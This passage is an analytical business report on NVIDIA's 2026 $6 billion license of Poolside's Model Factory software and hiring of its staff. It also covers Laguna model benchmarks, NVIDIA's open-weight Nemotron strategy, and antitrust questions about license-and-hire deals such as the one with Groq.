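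NVIDIA could probably also have sold the chips without Poolside. When the partnership ended, CoreWeave described demand for AI infrastructure as "relentless". According to Lockwood, the revenue CoreWeave expected from signed contracts grew from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 to about $104 billion in June 2026. That growth supports CoreWeave's description and Huang's point that equipment can go to another customer. But Poolside dropped out during a shortage, when replacement customers were easy to find. In a downturn, many startups could run out of money at once, and CoreWeave would be less able to absorb the loss. It lost $626 million in the second quarter of 2026, when its interest costs alone were $640 million.

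NVIDIA could have saved this sale if it had badly wanted it. The full $2 billion was about 3.5% of one quarter's revenue, and NVIDIA had just made $3.7 billion of strategic investments in a single quarter. But it seems to have let the deadline pass. NVIDIA may have shared the other investors' doubts about Poolside's models, or six weeks may have been too short to agree terms. It also had little to lose, since it would be paid for the chips whichever company rented them from CoreWeave.

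A weaker version of the circular financing argument fits these events better. When chips are scarce, investing in a customer affects who gets the chips more than how many NVIDIA sells. NVIDIA had a reason to care who got them, since its largest customers were designing their own chips. This would explain why it offered Poolside up to $1 billion but made half of that depend on Poolside meeting its fundraising targets.

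## The 2026 Poolside license and the view that NVIDIA is buying the means to build models

In August 2026, NVIDIA agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a license and offered jobs to most of the people who had built the startup's models. The deal is the best evidence that NVIDIA wants the means to build models itself. It also resembles an earlier deal with the chip startup Groq, which the US Justice Department is reportedly investigating.

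### The terms

According to Forkast, the newsletter Newcomer first reported the deal on 20 August, based on a letter Poolside had sent its investors. Poolside did not publish the letter and NVIDIA did not comment, so the terms come from journalists who saw the letter or spoke to people involved.

NVIDIA is paying $6 billion for a non-exclusive license to Model Factory, Poolside's internal software for building and testing models. It is also offering jobs to 109 Poolside employees and investing $1 billion in the company at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion. Poolside's three founders are staying. TNW reported that Poolside plans to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027.

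Poolside had already released the weights of its Laguna models, so NVIDIA could download them for free. Some accounts, such as 杨's summary of a Bloomberg report, therefore misdescribe the $6 billion as a fee for Poolside's models.

The 109 people were nearly all of Poolside's technical staff. In July, chief executive Eiso Kant said on a podcast that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, himself included, had worked on the company's latest model. Latent Space called the deal a reverse "execuhire", because in most earlier such deals the executives left and the employees stayed. Some of the 109 may have turned NVIDIA down.

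### NVIDIA's new stake and its possible share of the payout

The $1 billion buys up to 7.7% of Poolside, on top of whatever remains of NVIDIA's 2024 stake. According to 杨, the $12 billion valuation excludes the license fee. If it had included the fee, $6 billion of that value would have been cash about to leave the company.

As a shareholder, NVIDIA may get some of its money back. Bloomberg's report, as 杨 summarizes it, says existing shareholders will receive a payout and does not exclude NVIDIA. If Poolside pays in proportion to shareholdings, an investor with 3% would receive $180 million. NVIDIA's 2024 stake was certainly less than 17%, so even if its new shares also count, it would recover less than $1.4 billion and the license would cost it at least $4.6 billion. The terms of the preferred shares could change these figures, and NVIDIA may have agreed to give up its part of the payout.

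NVIDIA was probably not rescuing its old investment in Poolside, since it spent $7 billion and that investment was less than $500 million. Circular financing is a poor explanation too, because most of the money goes to Poolside's investors, who have no particular reason to spend it on chips. NVIDIA also doesn't seem to have mainly wanted to profit from Poolside's growth, because it spent six times as much on the license as on shares. Putting the whole $7 billion into shares at the same valuation would have bought it 37% of the company (7/19).

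### What Model Factory does

Before training a large model, developers run many experiments on small ones, for example to compare mixtures of training data. Model Factory automates much of this work. Poolside's *The Model Factory* says experiments that once took weeks to schedule now run in under an hour.

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes how Poolside's researchers write each experiment as code in a shared repository. The software records the inputs, settings and results, so a researcher can trace a finished model back to the documents it was trained on. Research and production use the same components, so a successful idea can go into the next large model with a change of settings. Poolside's first program for assigning chips to jobs sometimes took tens of minutes to place a job, and its replacement takes less than a minute.

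Choosing the learning rate shows why cheap experiments matter. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. Training can become unstable if it is too high and wastes computing power if it is too low, but testing many values on a full-size model would cost too much. Poolside instead trained small models of four sizes, with six learning rates and five amounts of data, and fitted a formula to the results:

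L = 10^4.488 × N^(−0.4639) × D^(−0.2661) × √(B/8)

Here L is the best learning rate, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, D is the number of training tokens, and B is the number of tokens in each training step, in millions. For Laguna XS.2, N was 3 billion, D was about 30 trillion and B was 24, which gives a learning rate of about 0.00055. Poolside used 0.0005 to be safe. Some caution made sense because XS.2 trained on about 60 times as much data as any of the small models used to derive the formula.

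Poolside released XS.2 five weeks after it started training the model. It reused the software and many of the design choices from the larger Laguna M.1, and made four main changes to the architecture and training after testing them on a smaller model. In another case, a researcher tried 500 architecture variants over a weekend, according to *Poolside’s Laguna S 2.1* in Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's newsletter.

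AI agents also use Model Factory to design and run experiments, watch for problems during training and analyze the results. Poolside expects them to eventually pursue research directions on their own. So NVIDIA licensed a system that already automates part of AI research, the use of coding agents that most concerns people who study AI risk.

It is unclear whether the deal is worth $6 billion to NVIDIA. Poolside has published many of its methods, and NVIDIA was already training large models, so it must have had its own software for this. The fee comes to $55 million for each person who received an offer. TNW quotes Amir Efrati of The Information, who wrote that it was not clear why NVIDIA was paying so much.

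One likely reason is that the software and the staff are worth more together. NVIDIA could have tried to hire the engineers without a license, but the engineers would have had to leave their code and Poolside's trade secrets behind. Poolside's investors would also have had good reason to fight losing almost the entire technical team. The fee gave them a reason to agree, and it presumably also rewards employees who own shares. This is an inference from the structure of the deal.

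### What the Laguna models achieved

Poolside released M.1 and XS.2 in April 2026, an improved XS 2.1 on 2 July and Laguna S 2.1 on 21 July. S 2.1 has 118 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them for each token. The table uses figures from Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) to compare it with other open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of the command-line test.

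| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna S 2.1 | Poolside | 118 billion | 8 billion | 70.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 550 billion | 55 billion | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 64.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 50 billion | 88.3 |

Laguna beat NVIDIA's Nemotron by almost 14 points with less than a quarter of the parameters. It also led on SWE-bench Multilingual, by 78.5 to 67.7. The comparison somewhat favors Poolside, because it built Laguna for coding and NVIDIA built Nemotron for a wider range of uses. But for most of the tests, Poolside used the highest score for each rival reported by the model's developer, the benchmark's creators or an independent leaderboard.

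S 2.1 was still well short of the best models. It placed 11th of 22 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model*, and Kimi K3 scored 18 points higher. Poolside had shown that a small team could build an efficient model quickly, but not that the same team could build one of the largest and strongest models. It had little chance to try without the cluster it had lost.

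### Nemotron and the open-model plan

NVIDIA has the chips that Poolside lacked. *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says that NVIDIA intends the newly hired engineers to work on Nemotron, its family of open-weight models. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026), which draws on the same newspaper, says that NVIDIA wants to build one of the world's most capable open-weight models. The model would compete with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3 and be a cheaper alternative to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. TNW reported that NVIDIA was working toward an open model with a trillion parameters.

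This plan was under way well before the Poolside deal. In March 2026, NVIDIA founded the Nemotron Coalition, whose members share data, expertise and computing power. They include Anysphere (under the name Cursor), Mistral, Perplexity, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, and their first joint model is to be the basis of Nemotron 4, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Companies Say the Risks of 'Open' Artificial Intelligence Models Are Worth It*. So both coding startups have contributed to NVIDIA's own models, or agreed to, since NVIDIA invested in them.

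The same month, gentic.news' *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion to Open-Source AI, Aiming to Reshape the Ecosystem* (2026) put NVIDIA's planned spending on open-weight models at $26 billion over five years. The article is a machine-written summary of other outlets' reports, so the figure is uncertain, especially the five-year period. If it is right, NVIDIA plans to spend an average of $5.2 billion a year, which is less than the Poolside license costs. It is not clear whether the license comes out of that budget.

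NVIDIA's other deals also suggest that it is buying the means to build models. Palazzolo reported that NVIDIA supplied $800 million of the $2 billion that Reflection AI raised in October 2025, far more than any other investor. In June 2026, NVIDIA was reported to have bought Kumo AI, whose models make predictions from business data, for $400 million. Kumo's three founders had moved to NVIDIA the month before, according to Fortune's *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* (2026).

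All this is strong evidence that NVIDIA wanted to build better models in August 2026, but much weaker evidence of why it first invested in Poolside in October 2024. Poolside had not yet released any Laguna models, and NVIDIA could hardly have known that the startup would lose a cluster and become willing to part with its engineers. NVIDIA also did not need shares to make such a deal. In 2025, Google licensed technology from the coding startup Windsurf and hired its chief executive without taking a stake. At most, the early investment gave NVIDIA a closer view of Poolside's work and made it easier to start negotiations.

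### How free models could sell chips

NVIDIA gives Nemotron away, so it must earn its money back elsewhere. A company that uses a free model instead of a closed one pays only for computing, not for the model developer's profit, so the same budget buys more computing, and much of that spending reaches NVIDIA. Free models also let governments and smaller companies run AI on their own hardware, which widens the market beyond the few large customers that now buy most of NVIDIA's chips. According to 杨, NVIDIA wants to keep AI from being concentrated in a few large companies.

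NVIDIA can also design its models to run best on its own products. Poolside already publishes a version of Laguna XS.2 in NVFP4, a compact number format that NVIDIA developed for its chips. Gear Live argues that this strategy can work even if Nemotron doesn't beat OpenAI's models, as long as many developers build on Nemotron. It adds that NVIDIA could use its own chips to train models if outside demand weakened. That would keep the chips in use but would not replace the lost revenue.

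The plan depends on people using a lot more AI as it gets cheaper. The telecom company AT&T sends 40% of its employees' AI use to open models and has cut its coding costs by 56% with a 2% loss in quality, according to a post summarized by Latent Space. At those prices, AT&T would have to do about 2.3 times as much coding with AI to spend what it spent before. Part of the saving was probably the closed labs' profit, so NVIDIA would need a smaller increase to earn more than before. But efficient models need fewer chips for each task, and Laguna S 2.1 can run on a single desktop machine. Users can also adapt an open-weight model to another company's chips.

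A bigger risk is that NVIDIA will compete with its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic buy enormous amounts of computing power and pay for it partly by selling access to their models. A strong free model would push down their prices, leaving them with less to spend on chips and more reason to look for another supplier. But they can't easily switch while chips are scarce, and Nemotron may not affect their prices much because Chinese labs already offer strong free models. NVIDIA's argument is weaker if chips become plentiful and the large labs have their own chip designs.

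Poolside's founders predict in their letter that open-source models will "fully" commoditize human-level abilities and that writing software will become a low-margin business. This would hurt Poolside's business of selling coding models but benefit NVIDIA, which sells the chips that models run on. The two companies could therefore share this forecast and both want the deal.

The letter says that more value will come from scientific problems that require real-world experiments, such as curing cancer. It does not say what Poolside will do about them, and the founders told investors they were "not ready to share the updated vision". Poolside still owns Model Factory and its existing models, but it would have to rebuild most of its technical team to develop new ones. Its data center business, now a separate company, continues in Texas.

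### The antitrust dispute

NVIDIA had already made similar deals with two hardware startups, Enfabrica and Groq. Enfabrica makes technology that links more than 100,000 AI chips to work as a single computer. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained models. The table compares the three deals, using figures from TNW and PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*. It also includes a lower estimate for Groq from Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

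| | Enfabrica | Groq | Poolside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | December 2025 | August 2026 |
| Reported price | More than $900 million | $17 billion to $20 billion | $6 billion |
| Staff NVIDIA hired or made offers to | Chief executive and others | Founder, president and others | 109 employees, but no founders |
| Later or current valuation of the startup | Unknown | $3.5 billion | $12 billion pre-money |

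Companies must report large mergers to US regulators, who can try to block them. A deal made up of a license and job offers may not have to be reported, because the startup keeps its owners. In a letter to Jensen Huang on 19 March 2026, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote that the Groq deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators" (Warren and Blumenthal (2026), in *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to Nvidia on Groq deal*). They noted that Groq competed with NVIDIA and cited a description of the deal as giving NVIDIA all of Groq's assets.

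In December, NVIDIA told PYMNTS, "We haven't acquired Groq." It said it had taken a non-exclusive license and hired some engineers. Poolside's letter similarly describes its own deal as "not an acquisition" and "not an acquihire" (an acquihire means buying a company mainly to get its staff).

The Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after the announcement and later sent NVIDIA a formal request for information, Reuters reported in September, citing the New York Times. The department could fine NVIDIA but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. An NVIDIA spokesperson responded that the Groq story showed the American system working to promote innovation and benefit consumers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, notes that the spokesperson defended the outcome without saying whether NVIDIA chose the structure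 to avoid a review. She also explains that the government could struggle to win because the question under antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. The government would have to show that the deal worked like a merger anyway.

One way to judge that is by how much of the company's value stayed behind. Groq's later valuation was about a fifth of what NVIDIA had paid, which suggests that most of the value had left. Poolside's valuation is twice the license fee, so on paper most of its value remains. But NVIDIA negotiated both the fee and the valuation, and no other investor is known to have paid that price. The $12 billion valuation is also hard to justify because Poolside has lost most of its model builders and has not yet announced a new plan.

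The competition case against the Poolside deal still looks weaker than the one against the Groq deal. Groq designed an alternative to NVIDIA's main product, whereas Poolside competed in a crowded model market that NVIDIA does not dominate. Poolside had also concluded that it could not afford to keep up with the leading labs. But it might have kept releasing good small models, and there were already few Western open-weight developers. A separate concern is that NVIDIA is the main supplier of scarce chips, and a startup that can't get enough of them may have little choice but to make a deal. There is no evidence that NVIDIA withheld chips from Poolside, and in 2025 NVIDIA had been in talks to help pay for them.

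NVIDIA also buys companies outright. Besides Kumo, it bought SchedMD, which develops software for scheduling work on large computer clusters, in December 2025. A purchase of Kumo's reported size would normally require a notice to US regulators. But a review of a $400 million purchase is a much smaller obstacle than a review of one worth $6 billion or $20 billion, so these purchases don't show why NVIDIA chose licenses for the larger deals. No authority appears to have announced an inquiry into the Poolside deal.
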